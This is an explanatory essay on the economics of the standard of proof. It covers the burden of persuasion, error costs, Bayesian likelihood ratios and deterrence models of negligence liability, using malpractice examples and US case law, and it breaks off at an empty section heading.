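# The Optimal Standard of Proof and Whether Preponderance of the Evidence Is Efficient

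## Who must produce evidence, who must persuade, and how strong the proof must be

A standard of proof sets how strong the evidence must be before a court or other decision-maker treats a claim as established. In the United States and other common-law countries, the ordinary standard in civil cases is preponderance of the evidence, which most courts and commentators read as "more likely than not". Criminal courts require proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, found that many textbooks on evidence and procedure give little or no reason for these standards. Legal scholars and economists disagree about whether preponderance is efficient, in the sense that no other standard would leave people better off overall. Agencies face the same problem when they must decide on uncertain evidence whether to permit a drug, a merger or an AI system.

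Lawyers often use "burden of proof" to mean several things. Suppose a patient wakes from an operation with a damaged nerve in her arm and sues the surgeon for negligence, or failing to take reasonable care. The burden of production requires her to bring some evidence of carelessness, or the judge will end the case before a jury considers it. If the jury hears evidence from both sides and is still unsure who is right, the burden of persuasion determines who loses. The standard of proof sets how sure the jury must be before it finds the surgeon at fault.

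### Producing evidence and persuading the court

James Bradley Thayer, an American scholar of evidence law, separated the burden of producing evidence from the burden of persuasion in an article of 1890. Stein (1996), in *Allocating the Burden of Proof in Sales Litigation*, explains that the separation matters because the two burdens need different justifications. When a patient sues over an operation performed while the patient was unconscious, the surgeon knows what happened in the operating theatre and the patient does not. This advantage is a good reason to make the surgeon produce the records and give an account, but a poor reason to make the surgeon lose if the jury still cannot decide after considering them, because by then the surgeon's advantage has gone.

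Stein was answering Jody Kraus, a law professor who had argued that in disputes over defective goods, the party with better access to the evidence should also bear the burden of persuasion. Stein replied that this rule gives a selfish litigant no reason to reveal damaging evidence, since doing so would make defeat on the point certain rather than only probable.

Courts do not always keep to Thayer's line. *The Jury and the Risk of Nonpersuasion* (Winter, 1971) gives the example of a dispute over whether a driver had permission to use a car. A court may put the burden on the car's owner because the owner is better placed to know. One lawsuit can also contain several burdens. If the surgeon replies that the patient's own carelessness caused the injury, a defence called contributory negligence, the surgeon may have to prove this. Winter attributes this burden to the law's disfavour of the defence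 rather than to who holds the evidence.

For injuries like the patient's, American courts have the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). The California Supreme Court listed its conditions in *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944). The accident must be of a kind that ordinarily does not happen without negligence, its cause must have been under the defendant's exclusive control, and the claimant must not have contributed to it. When these conditions hold, the defendant has to produce evidence of what happened. Allen (1994), in *How Presumptions Should Be Allocated*, traces the doctrine to a time before modern discovery, the pretrial procedure that lets each side make the other hand over evidence. Without a rule like this, people with good claims would have repeatedly lost because their opponents held the proof.

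Allen also qualifies Thayer's separation. To decide whether the patient has produced enough evidence, the judge asks whether a reasonable jury, applying the relevant standard of proof, could find in her favour. Winter stresses that the judge need not think the jury should do so. The burden of production therefore depends on the standard of proof. Testimony that would get her case to a jury under preponderance might not be enough if she had to prove fault beyond a reasonable doubt.

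### How the burden of persuasion and the standard interact

A 95% standard of proof strongly protects defendants only if the claimant has to meet it. Suppose a patient sues a surgeon, and let *p* be the probability, on all the evidence, that the surgeon was at fault, and *t* the standard. If the patient must prove fault, she wins only when *p* is greater than *t*. If the surgeon must disprove fault, the surgeon wins only when 1 − *p* is greater than *t*, so the patient wins whenever *p* is at least 1 − *t*.

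| Standard (*t*) | Patient must prove fault: she wins if fault is | Surgeon must disprove fault: she wins if fault is |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | more than 50% likely | at least 50% likely |
| 75% | more than 75% likely | at least 25% likely |
| 95% | more than 95% likely | at least 5% likely |

If the standard of proof is 95%, moving the burden of persuasion from one side to the other reverses the result in every case where the probability of fault lies between 5% and 95%. If the standard is 50%, moving the burden changes the result only in an exact tie. Winter concluded that in civil cases the burden of persuasion only breaks ties. He would break them in the defendant's favour because groundless lawsuits cost more than groundless defences. By the time a defendant raises a groundless defence, both sides have already hired lawyers. He admitted that this was not a weighty reason, only better than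 flipping a coin.

Exact ties almost never happen if the strength of evidence varies continuously. But Kaplow suggests that jurors may experience a range of close cases as ties, so a claimant who bears the burden needs something like 55% in practice. If so, the burden would decide the cases between 45% and 55%, and would matter somewhat more than Winter allowed.

In *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court decided only how strong the proof must be. Sales representatives for a food distributor had sued for overtime pay, and the company answered that they were "outside salesmen", whom the statute exempts from overtime. The employer had the burden of persuasion. The lower courts required it to prove the exemption by clear and convincing evidence, an intermediate standard, and the trial court held that it had failed to do so. The Supreme Court held unanimously that preponderance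 was enough. If clear and convincing evidence means a 75% probability, the lower courts' rule gave the employees overtime whenever there was at least a 25% chance that they were entitled to it. Under preponderance, the chance had to be at least 50%. The employees had argued for the stricter standard partly because employers control much of the evidence. The justices answered that this is also true in discrimination suits, where preponderance applies.

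### The named standards and the numbers attached to them

Preponderance is the default in American civil litigation. In the overtime case, the Supreme Court listed the main grounds for departing from it: a statute may set a higher standard, the Constitution may require one, or the government may seek to take unusually coercive action against an individual. The government needs clear and convincing evidence to confine someone to a psychiatric hospital, end a parent's rights over a child, or take away a person's citizenship. Criminal convictions require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, the most demanding of the three standards.

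Commentators usually put preponderance at anything above 50%, and some courts have even set the minimum at 50.1%, according to *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016), an article in *Judicature*. Kaplow loosely equates clear and convincing evidence with 75% and proof beyond a reasonable doubt with 95%. In a survey of federal judges published by the legal scholar C. M. A. McCauliff in 1982, the answers averaged about 75% for the first of these standards and 90% for the second. The averages hide considerable disagreement. In an earlier survey by Rita Simon and Linda Mahan, roughly a third of the judges who replied equated proof beyond a reasonable doubt with complete certainty, a third chose 90% or 95%, and a third chose 80%.

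Courts resist such numbers, above all in criminal cases. *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt* (Pi, Parisi and Luppi, 2019) collects many American decisions that discourage or bar judges from defining reasonable doubt for a jury at all. The same courts readily quote William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, who thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. Pi and colleagues find this odd, because the ratio seems to imply a number. At least one judge, Weinstein in *United States v. Fatico* (1978), drew that inference and wrote that Blackstone would have put the standard somewhat above 90%. A ratio of ten to one gives a standard of ten elevenths, or about 91%, if it means that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. If it instead describes how many errors of each kind occur, it doesn't determine a standard,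 because those numbers also depend on how many guilty and innocent people come to trial and on how clear the evidence against them is.

The difficulty of measuring persuasiveness supports the courts' reluctance to quantify the standard of proof. Winter thought that one could quantify the preponderance standard, but not how persuasive the evidence is in a particular case. This does no harm under preponderance, because jurors need only decide which side is more persuasive. But an instruction to convict only if the chance of innocence is below one in twenty would require them to measure that chance, which nobody knows how to do.

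In one robbery case, the only evidence against a juvenile was an eyewitness who rated her certainty at "seven or eight" out of ten. In 2004 the District of Columbia Court of Appeals reversed the finding of guilt by two votes to one, relying partly on Simon and Mahan's survey to show that judges expect more than 70% or 80% certainty. The dissenting judge called the effort to quantify reasonable doubt "a search for fool's gold".

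Preponderance of the evidence, the default standard in civil cases, is relatively recent. Leubsdorf (2015), in *The Surprising History of the Preponderance Standard of Civil Proof*, found no references to it before the late eighteenth century, after lawyers and judges had begun to speak of proof beyond a reasonable doubt. American judges began instructing juries about it in the middle of the nineteenth century, and English judges began later.

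### Two kinds of error

Mistaken liability means holding liable someone who did not do the harmful act, such as a careful surgeon, and mistaken exoneration means clearing someone who did, such as a careless one. If the evidence stays the same, a court that changes its standard of proof to make fewer errors of one kind will make more of the other.

Kaplow compares the standard of proof to the cutoff on a medical test. People with a disease tend to score higher than people without it, but the two ranges overlap, so any cutoff for treatment will leave some healthy people above it and some sick people below. Evidence in court overlaps in a similar way. Careless surgeons usually leave stronger signs of carelessness than careful ones do, but not always. Kaplow draws the strength of the evidence for harmful and harmless acts as two overlapping bell curves. With the threshold where his curves cross,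 about 95% of the harmful acts that reach court lead to liability, as do about 5% of the harmless ones.

Suppose the court considers a 5% rate of mistaken liability too high and raises the threshold until only 1% of harmless acts lead to liability. If the curves are normal distributions of equal width, the share of harmful acts that escape liability then rises from 5% to about 17%. With 100 acts of each kind, the court makes four fewer mistaken findings of liability but about twelve more mistaken exonerations. Lowering the threshold has the opposite effect. A court could eliminate mistaken exonerations by holding everyone liable, or mistaken liability by holding no one liable.

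Better evidence, such as more precise medical records or more reliable witnesses, makes it easier to distinguish defendants who should be held liable from those who should not. A court can then reduce both mistaken findings of liability and mistaken refusals to find it. In Kaplow's account, roughly, the accuracy of the legal system determines how many errors there are, and the standard of proof determines how they divide between the two kinds. The best division depends on how much harm each kind of error does. One familiar defence of the 50% standard is that the two are equally harmful in civil cases.

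### From the strength of the evidence to a probability

The threshold in the bell-curve picture is a level of evidence, whereas "more likely than not" is a statement about probability. To get from one to the other, a court also needs to know how common harmful acts are among the cases it hears. Kaplow illustrates this with an example. Suppose a tribunal hears 200 cases, 100 involving harmful acts and 100 involving harmless ones. A certain body of evidence appears in 10% of the harmful cases and 5% of the harmless ones, so the tribunal sees it in ten harmful cases and five harmless ones. Given this evidence, the probability that the act was harmful is ten in fifteen, or two-thirds.

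If the evidence stays the same but the mix of cases changes to 20 harmful acts and 100 harmless ones, the evidence appears in two harmful cases (10% of 20) and, as before, in five harmless ones. The probability that the act was harmful drops to two in seven, about 29%. A tribunal that reads preponderance as a probability above 50% would find liability in the original mix but not in the new one.

Three terms describe what happened. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Here it is 10% divided by 5%, or 2, and it is the same in both versions. The base rate, or prior, is the share of cases of this kind in which the claim is true, before anyone looks at the evidence in the particular case; it falls from one half to one sixth. The posterior probability is the result of combining the two, and it falls from two-thirds to two-sevenths.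 The rule for combining them, Bayes' theorem, is simplest when one works with odds, the ratio of true claims to false ones:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

In the original mix the odds before the evidence are 100 to 100, and multiplying by 2 gives 2 to 1. In the altered mix they are 20 to 100, and multiplying by 2 gives 2 to 5.

People easily confuse the probability of the evidence given the claim with the probability of the claim given the evidence. Pandya (2025) distinguishes the two in *Relevance, Probative Value, and Preponderance of the Evidence*, a handout for law students. The 10% in Kaplow's example is the probability of seeing this evidence if the act was harmful, not the probability that the act was harmful given this evidence.

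The formula also gives the strength of evidence that each standard requires. If harmful and harmless acts are equally common, a posterior probability above 50% requires a likelihood ratio above 1, a 75% standard requires a ratio above 3, and a 95% standard requires a ratio above 19. With 20 harmful acts to 100 harmless ones, each ratio is five times as large, so a 95% standard requires evidence more than 95 times as probable if the act was harmful as if it was harmless. A high base rate of harmful acts lowers the required ratio. In another of Kaplow's examples, there are 200 harmful acts and 25 harmless ones, and the evidence appears in 2% of the harmful cases and 8% of the harmless ones. The evidence is four times as probable if the act was harmless, but the tribunal would see it in four harmful cases and two harmless ones, so the probability that the act was harmful is again two-thirds.

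Real areas of law may differ this much. American courts have justified strict requirements for predatory pricing claims, which accuse a firm of cutting prices to drive out rivals, largely on the ground that most such suits attack legitimate competition. Kaplow suggests that drunk driving may have been the reverse when penalties were low and the police stopped only the most erratic drivers, so that nearly everyone who reached court had been drunk. Scholars disagree about whether a court should count such background frequencies against a party. They also disagree about what preponderance means, with some reading it as a posterior probability above 50% and others as a likelihood ratio above 1.

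## The argument from equally costly errors

The oldest and most common defence of preponderance is that mistaken liability and mistaken exoneration are about equally bad in civil cases. If so, a court should make as few mistakes as possible, which means deciding each case for the side more likely to be right. John Kaplan, an American law professor, set out this reasoning in a 1968 article, *Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process*. Decision theory is the study of how to choose when the outcome is uncertain.

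Two years later, Justice John Marshall Harlan cited Kaplan's article in his concurrence in *In re Winship* (1970). The U.S. Supreme Court was hearing the appeal of a twelve-year-old boy accused of stealing $112. The trial judge had found against him by a preponderance, as New York law allowed, while admitting that the evidence might not prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. The Court held that the Constitution required the stricter standard. Harlan wrote that because the standard affects which of the two errors a court makes more often, the choice should reflect their "comparative social disutility", meaning how much harm each does. He thought the two errors equally serious in a private suit for money, but thought it far worse to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one.

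Richard Posner, a federal judge and leading figure in the economic analysis of law, took the same view of civil cases. In a textbook passage that Kaplow quotes, Posner saw no reason to suppose that wrongly holding a defendant liable costs more on average than wrongly clearing one in the typical civil trial. A claimant should therefore win if the claim is even slightly more likely to be valid than not.

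The U.S. Supreme Court gave a slightly different reason in *Grogan v. Garner* (1991), where it presumed that the preponderance standard applies between private litigants because it divides the risk of error roughly equally between them. A man who had lost a fraud suit had filed for bankruptcy, and the Court held that his victims needed only a preponderance of the evidence to stop him from escaping the debt.

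### From the costs of error to a standard

Let *C*₁ be the cost of mistaken liability, *C*₂ the cost of mistaken exoneration, and *p* the posterior probability that a surgeon was at fault. If the court holds the surgeon liable, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*₁. If it clears the surgeon, the expected cost is *p* × *C*₂. Liability is the cheaper choice when

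*p* × *C*₂ > (1 − *p*) × *C*₁

Adding *p* × *C*₁ to both sides and dividing by *C*₁ + *C*₂ gives the standard of proof:

*p* > *C*₁ / (*C*₁ + *C*₂)

If the two errors are equally costly, the standard is 50%. If mistaken liability is three times as costly as mistaken exoneration, the standard is 75%. If it is 19 times as costly, the standard is 95%, so anyone who insists on 95% to minimise the cost of errors must think mistaken liability is that much worse. Kaplan's version, which *The Uncertainty of Proof* sets out for a criminal jury, is the same formula with the numerator and denominator divided by *C*₁.

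Correct decisions can have costs too, since even a justified prison sentence is expensive. *The civil standard of proof* (Schweizer, 2013) uses a version of the formula that includes these costs. In this version, *C*₁ is how much worse it is to hold a careful surgeon liable than to clear them, and *C*₂ is how much worse it is to clear a careless surgeon than to hold them liable.

To see why a 50% threshold minimises the number of errors, suppose a court hears 500 suits against surgeons. The evidence sorts them into five groups of 100, in which the probability of fault is 10%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 98%. If these probabilities are accurate, ten surgeons in the first group were at fault, forty in the second, and so on. The last two columns of the table show the total cost of the errors, counting each mistaken exoneration as 1.

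| Standard | Mistaken liability | Mistaken exoneration | All errors | Cost if mistaken liability counts as 3 | Cost if mistaken liability counts as 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 122 | 10 | 132 | 376 | 2,328 |
| 50% | 62 | 50 | **112** | 236 | 1,228 |
| 75% | 22 | 110 | 132 | **176** | 528 |
| 95% | 2 | 190 | 192 | 196 | **228** |

Raising the standard from 50% to 75% clears the surgeons in the 60% group. This spares 40 careful surgeons but also lets off 60 careless ones, so the court makes 20 more mistakes. Lowering the standard to 25% makes the surgeons in the 40% group liable, which catches 40 careless surgeons but wrongly holds 60 careful ones liable, again adding 20 mistakes. No standard produces fewer errors than 50%, because at 50% the court already picks the more probable side in every group. When holding a careful surgeon liable does more harm than mistakenly clearing a careless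 one, a higher standard is worth the extra errors.

The same arithmetic raises a problem for the reason given in *Grogan*. A 50% standard keeps the total number of errors down, but it does not always divide them equally between plaintiffs and defendants. In the table the split is fairly even, at 62 to 50. But if every suit belonged to the 60% group, the court would hold every surgeon liable, and all of its mistakes would fall on defendants. This example does not affect Posner's argument, which concerns only the total cost.

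If the two errors are equally costly, the rule with the lowest cost also gets the most cases right. This answers, for that case, an objection to Kaplan in MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes, *Session 13: Kaplan, "Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process"*, that jurors should aim at the truth rather than at the lowest cost. Tribe, in *Trial by Mathematics*, objected more broadly that lawyers had greatly exaggerated the usefulness of mathematical methods, both in trials and in designing procedure, and that these methods conflict with other important values. Posner did not want judges to teach jurors probability theory, but he recommended it for evaluating the rules of evidence, in a passage that Dale (2022) quotes in *On Rational Jurisprudence*.

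### Whether the two errors cost the same

When only money is at stake, the case for treating the two kinds of error as equally costly is simple. If a court wrongly orders a surgeon to pay $100,000, the surgeon is $100,000 worse off than he should be. If it wrongly dismisses the claim, the patient is worse off by the same amount. Mike Redmayne, a scholar of evidence law, wrote in 1999 that there is usually no reason to value the defendant's rights above the claimant's.

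Judges seldom say much more than this. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the Supreme Court explained the civil standard by saying society has only a "minimal concern" with the outcome of private disputes over money. Kaplow replies that if this were true, one might wonder why civil litigation should exist. He suspects that much of the appeal of 50% comes from its being a focal point, a number people settle on because it stands out. The only other focal points are 0% and 100%, which nobody wants as the standard.

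Schweizer gave Swiss judges, judicial clerks and conciliation officers an imaginary 100,000 francs to spend on preventing any of the four possible outcomes, correct or mistaken, of a dispute over an unpaid loan. Of the 47 who followed the instructions, 34 split the whole sum equally between preventing mistaken liability and preventing mistaken exoneration. The average answers imply a standard of 51%. Yet Swiss law officially requires the judge's full conviction, which legal scholars who attach a number to it usually put above 90%. Under the formula, a standard that high would make sense only if mistaken liability were more than nine times as costly as mistaken exoneration. But the case Schweizer chose favoured equal weights, because the two parties had similar wealth and income and disagreed only about whether one had lent the other money. The survey also measured respondents' beliefs about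 the costs, which may differ from the actual costs.

The two errors may not be equally costly even when the sums are equal, because people tend to feel a loss about twice as strongly as a gain of the same size (loss aversion). A defendant who has to pay suffers a loss, whereas a claimant who fails to collect misses a gain. With a common estimate of 2.25 for the ratio of how strongly people feel losses and gains, the formula gives a standard of 2.25 / 3.25, or about 69%. Eyal Zamir and Ilana Ritov, whose 2012 study Schweizer discusses, estimated that Israeli trial lawyers required about 70%, although Israeli law uses preponderance. Omission bias, the tendency to judge harm done by acting more harshly than harm done by failing to act, would also raise the standard, because a court acts when it orders payment and leaves things as they are when it dismisses a claim.

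The match between 69% and 70% may be a coincidence. Zamir and Ritov also tested a version of the case in which the claimant asked only for a declaration, so that a win would not change who held the money. If loss aversion explained the high threshold, the threshold should have been lower in this version, but they found no difference. It is also unclear whose loss should count. Experiments suggest that litigants measure gains and losses from their position just before trial, which supports Zamir and Ritov's account. But a court that aims to undo wrongful injuries has reason to compare a patient with a damaged nerve to her position before the operation, and by that measure a mistaken exoneration leaves her with a loss as well.

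In some areas of civil law, courts treat the errors as unequal. Hazel (2024), in *Asymmetric Error Costs in Civil Law*, lists deportation, defamation, antitrust, challenges to patents and the discipline of lawyers, among others. His main example is *New York Times v. Sullivan*, in which an Alabama official sued over inaccuracies in a newspaper advertisement. The Supreme Court reasoned that wrongly punishing speech about public affairs does more harm than letting some false statements go unpunished. It therefore required public officials to prove with "convincing clarity" that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth.

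A defender of preponderance can accept every item on Hazel's list. The formula gives a higher standard wherever mistaken liability does more harm than a mistaken denial of liability, and Posner claimed only that the two errors are equally harmful in the typical case. But the courts apply this reasoning unevenly. A finding of fraud damages a reputation in any court, yet when Congress wrote the current bankruptcy code, many states required clear and convincing evidence of fraud, while Congress had generally chosen preponderance for federal fraud claims. No one appears to have measured the harm of the two errors in either setting. Dale raises a related difficulty in criminal law, where the harms of error vary from crime to crime, so no single threshold can be best for all crimes.

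### High stakes alone do not justify a higher standard

Lawyers often defend the criminal standard by pointing to how much the accused stands to lose. The majority in *Winship* stressed the loss of liberty and the stigma of a conviction. Kaplow objects that high stakes make mistaken acquittals worse too. If both costs are multiplied by the same number *k*, the standard does not move:

*kC*₁ / (*kC*₁ + *kC*₂) = *C*₁ / (*C*₁ + *C*₂)

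A dispute over $10 million therefore calls for the same standard as a dispute over $10,000, provided that both errors become a thousand times as costly. Convicting an innocent person of murder is worse than convicting one of shoplifting because the sentence is longer, but freeing a murderer is also worse than freeing a shoplifter. The standard should be higher for murder only if the harm from a wrongful conviction grows by a larger proportion than the harm from a wrongful acquittal.

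Kaplow illustrates the point with medicine. A doctor deciding whether to operate would ask how much the operation helps people who have the disease and how much it harms people who do not. Nobody would say that leaving ten sick patients untreated is better than operating on one healthy person because the operation is drastic and the disease grave. If missing the disease is 19 times as bad as operating needlessly, then under the formula surgery is warranted whenever the probability of disease exceeds 5%, however drastic the operation.

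In the better judicial arguments, judges do compare the two sides. Harlan acknowledged that letting a guilty youth go free does harm, but judged that wrongly declaring an innocent one delinquent was far worse. In *Addington*, which set the intermediate standard for psychiatric confinement, the U.S. Supreme Court weighed the patient's liberty against the state's interests in providing care and protecting the community. In *Grogan*, the Court weighed the debtor's wish for a fresh start against the interests of the people he had defrauded, although the exception it mentioned for "particularly important individual interests" sounds like an appeal to the stakes alone.

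Better evidence can reduce both kinds of error, so a court has more reason to want it when the stakes are high. Posner (1999) argues in *An Economic Approach to the Law of Evidence* that opposing litigants tend to supply it without being asked, because they search harder when more money is at stake and when the case is close.

### Evidence that the courts refuse to hear

A court that only wanted to minimise errors would use all the information that bears on a claim, but common-law courts exclude some of it. Demougin and Fluet (2004), in *Deterrence vs Judicial Error*, imagine studies showing that female physicians are generally more careful than male ones. A court would presumably not let this influence a malpractice case. The usual rules also exclude evidence of a physician's character and of negligence on other occasions. Demougin and Fluet conclude that preponderance, as common-law courts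 apply it, does not minimise errors.

Excluding evidence can lead to more mistakes. Suppose that half of all sued surgeons were at fault, but that the share is two-thirds among those with earlier findings of negligence. Suppose also that the evidence about a particular operation is one and a half times as probable if the surgeon was careful as if he was careless. A court that ignores the surgeon's record starts from odds of 1 to 1, arrives at 2 to 3, or a 40% probability of fault, and clears the surgeon. A court that uses the record starts from 2 to 1, arrives at 4 to 3, or about 57%, and finds the surgeon liable. In 100 such cases against surgeons with bad records, the first court wrongly clears about 57 surgeons, and the second wrongly finds about 43 liable.

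One of Posner's two replies is that jurors may misjudge some kinds of evidence, so a judge may improve their verdicts by keeping prejudicial material from them. This reply is more persuasive when the evidence is gossip about a surgeon's character than when it is a reliable statistic whose weight an expert could explain.

Posner's other reply is that litigants will produce less evidence once they know that a court relies heavily on its expectations. Suppose a judge starts a trial thinking the odds of guilt are 100 to 1. Even if the evidence favours innocence by 8 to 1, the judge still ends up at 12.5 to 1 for guilt, so the parties have little reason to produce much evidence. Over time the judge's expectations will become less accurate, because they came from earlier trials in which the parties had produced a lot. Posner would therefore like courts to start from odds of 1 to 1. Ignoring background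 information might reduce errors in the long run, even though it increases them in a particular case.

Whether it does depends on how much evidence the litigants would otherwise withhold, and Posner's example does not settle this. The reply also changes the argument for preponderance, because the calculation with 500 suits was about how to use a given body of evidence, while Posner's defence of ignoring background odds relies on the rules changing what evidence the court sees.

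### Whether the flow of cases can be taken as given

The error-cost calculation also treats the number of careful and careless surgeons in court as fixed. This is reasonable for a judge deciding a single case, since the surgeon has already operated and the verdict can't change how carefully they did it. But courts announce a standard in advance and apply it to thousands of cases. If surgeons and patients respond to the standard, raising it from 50% to 75% will change the mix of cases as well as the decisions, and the table will no longer predict the result. Kaplow argues that in plausible settings a stricter standard can even increase the number of false convictions.

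The costs *C*₁ and *C*₂ raise a similar problem. When a court wrongly clears a careless surgeon, the patient loses the money and the surgeon keeps it, so society as a whole is not obviously poorer. Kaplow acknowledges that his comparison with medicine fails here, because a verdict cannot undo an injury the way treatment can cure a patient. He thinks the main social costs come from how people behave beforehand. The prospect of mistaken exoneration weakens deterrence, and the prospect of mistaken liability causes chilling, as when doctors turn away high-risk patients. These two effects need not be equal just because the same sum of money changes hands.

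One can reply that a wrong verdict is an injustice whatever its effect on behaviour. Demougin and Fluet's model allows for this by weighing judicial error separately from the costs of accidents and of taking care. If that weight is large and injustice to either side counts equally, the case for minimising errors recovers much of its strength, but if the weight is small, the best standard depends mostly on incentives. Page's *On the Meaning of the Preponderance Test* applies Posner's criterion of economic efficiency to chemical hazards, where past decisions affect the precautions firms take later, and reaches somewhat different results. Demougin and Fluet also start from incentives, but argue that preponderance, combined with the exclusion of background evidence, gives people the strongest reason to take care.

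## The argument that preponderance best rewards taking care

The threat of a lawsuit, however large the damages, gives a surgeon reason to be careful only if care lowers his chance of losing. Demougin and Fluet looked for the standard of proof that maximizes the difference between a careless surgeon's chance of losing and a careful surgeon's. Under their assumptions, that standard is preponderance, meaning a likelihood ratio above 1. The court holds the surgeon liable whenever the accident and the other evidence are together more probable if he was careless than if he was careful.

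### What a surgeon gains by taking care

In the model, people do something useful but risky, such as surgery, and each chooses between high and low care. An accident causes a loss *L* and has probability *p*ₕ with high care and a larger probability *p*ₗ with low care. High care requires money, time or effort worth *c* to the surgeon. This amount varies between surgeons and operations, and the court cannot observe it. Everyone is risk-neutral, so a 10% chance of losing 1,000 is as bad for them as a certain loss of 100.

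High care benefits society when it costs less than the accident losses it prevents on average, that is, when *c* is below (*p*ₗ − *p*ₕ) × *L*. Demougin and Fluet assume this always holds. They also assume that the surgeon's wealth, *w*, is smaller than the loss, so he can never pay for all the harm he causes.

Suppose the surgeon has wealth of 1,000 and an accident would cause a loss of 5,000. The accident risk is 0.2 with low care and 0.1 with high care, so high care is worth up to (0.2 − 0.1) × 5,000 = 500 to society. Under strict liability, a person pays for any harm he causes, however careful he was. But the surgeon can pay at most 1,000, so high care reduces his expected payment by only (0.2 − 0.1) × 1,000 = 100, and he will not spend more than that on it.

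A negligence rule can do better because it makes surgeons liable only for carelessness. If courts never made mistakes, a careless surgeon would expect to pay 0.2 × 1,000 = 200 and a careful one would pay nothing, so surgeons would take care whenever it cost less than 200. Those for whom care costs more would still be careless.

Real courts have to rely on imperfect evidence. Let αₗ be the chance that the court holds a careless surgeon liable after an accident, and αₕ the chance that it holds a careful one liable. The careless surgeon expects to pay *w* × *p*ₗαₗ. The careful one expects to pay *w* × *p*ₕαₕ, and also bears the cost of care. He therefore takes care when

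*c* ≤ *w*(*p*ₗαₗ − *p*ₕαₕ)

The expression in brackets measures deterrence, the amount by which carelessness raises the surgeon's chance of having to pay. Mistaken exoneration lowers the first term and mistaken liability raises the second, so both errors weaken the surgeon's incentive to take care. Since his wealth is fixed, the standard of proof can change his behaviour only by changing this expression.

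### Why the best cutoff is a likelihood ratio of 1

After an accident, let *f*ₗ(*x*) be the probability that the evidence turns out to be *x* if the surgeon took low care, and *f*ₕ(*x*) the probability if he took high care. Suppose the court decides to impose liability whenever it sees *x*. This adds *p*ₗ*f*ₗ(*x*) to a careless surgeon's chance of paying and *p*ₕ*f*ₕ(*x*) to a careful surgeon's. The bracket grows if

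*p*ₗ*f*ₗ(*x*) > *p*ₕ*f*ₕ(*x*)

and shrinks if the inequality points the other way. The contributions of different kinds of evidence simply add up, so the court can settle each one separately. It gets the largest total by imposing liability on exactly the evidence that satisfies the inequality.

In the example, the evidence after an accident can be bad, mixed or good for the surgeon. The last column of the table shows how holding the surgeon liable on each kind of evidence affects deterrence.

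| Evidence | Probability after an accident with low care | Probability after an accident with high care | Chance of an accident and this evidence, low care | Chance of an accident and this evidence, high care | Effect of liability on deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.02 | +0.10 |
| Mixed | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.03 | +0.03 |
| Good | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.03 |

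Under preponderance, the court imposes liability on bad or mixed evidence, and deterrence is 0.10 + 0.03 = 0.13. If the court requires bad evidence, deterrence is 0.10. If it imposes liability after every accident, deterrence is also 0.10, because imposing liability on good evidence reduces deterrence by 0.03. Surgeons with wealth of 1,000 take care costing up to 130 under preponderance and up to 100 under either alternative.

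Mixed evidence is equally probable whether the surgeon was careful or careless, so a finding against the surgeon rests on the accident itself, which is twice as likely with low care. A court that considered only the medical records and the witnesses would find them evenly balanced, and if it then ruled for the surgeon, deterrence would fall back to 0.10. The result therefore requires the court to treat the accident as evidence, much as courts do under *res ipsa loquitur*. If the records and witnesses were completely uninformative, the same rule would make surgeons pay after every accident, which is strict liability. A negligence rule can deter better than strict liability only if some evidence is strong enough to make care the more probable explanation despite the accident.

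Under preponderance, half of the careful surgeons who have an accident in this example lose in court, because mixed or bad evidence appears in half of their cases. Demougin and Fluet can accept this because their measure of deterrence counts a careful surgeon's risk before the operation, which is only 5%, and because a payment from surgeon to patient is not a loss to society. They leave out chilling, since every surgeon in the model keeps operating. The calculation also never uses the share of surgeons who are careful, so a court that follows it ignores base rates.

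When evidence comes in fine gradations, one can calculate how much deterrence a court loses by choosing a standard other than preponderance. Let *k* be the likelihood ratio the court requires. If relaxing the standard slightly raises a careful surgeon's risk of paying by a small amount ε, it raises a careless surgeon's risk by *k* × ε. Deterrence, the difference between the two risks, changes by (*k* − 1) × ε. At a ratio of 3, deterrence rises by twice as much as the careful surgeon's risk. At a ratio of 1 it does not change, and below 1 it falls.

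Deterrence therefore peaks at a ratio of 1, but a court that moves a little away from that ratio gives up almost none of it. Even a modest concern about something else, such as the injustice of a wrong verdict, is thus enough to move the best standard away from preponderance.

### Who bears the burden of persuasion

If the standard of proof is a likelihood ratio of 1 or a 50% probability, moving the burden of persuasion changes the result only in an exact tie. Even then, who bears the burden doesn't affect deterrence, because evidence that is equally probable whether or not the defendant took care adds zero to the bracket.

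Suppose instead that the court requires a ratio above 3. With the accident included, the ratio for low care is 6 on bad evidence and 2 on mixed evidence, so a patient who bears the burden wins only when the evidence is bad. Good evidence favours care by only 2.5 to 1, so a surgeon who bears the burden loses after every accident. Deterrence happens to be 0.10 under both rules, but 20% of careful surgeons who have an accident lose when the patient bears the burden, and all of them lose when the surgeon bears it.

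This reasoning assumes that the court sees the same evidence whoever bears the burden. When evidence may be missing, the burden of production affects deterrence too. Fluet's (2020) survey of the economics of proof, *L'économie de la preuve judiciaire*, gives a simple model of an operation in which a fault always leads to complications, but complications also occur without one.

Suppose complications follow 30% of faultless operations. The patient can obtain conclusive proof of what happened half the time, and the surgeon can obtain it 80% of the time. If the patient has to produce the proof, a careless surgeon loses half the time and a careful one never does, so taking care lowers the surgeon's chance of losing by 50 percentage points. If the surgeon has to produce it, a careless surgeon always loses. A careful one loses when there are complications and he lacks proof, which happens 0.3 ×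 0.2 = 6% of the time, so taking care lowers his chance of losing by 94 points.

Fluet uses this model to explain why French courts increasingly presume fault in certain medical accidents. The presumption has spread mainly where the accident is strong evidence of fault or where further evidence is hard to get. Judges moved only by sympathy for injured patients, the explanation many observers had given, would have had little reason to limit the presumption largely to those cases.

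### When the parties hold the evidence

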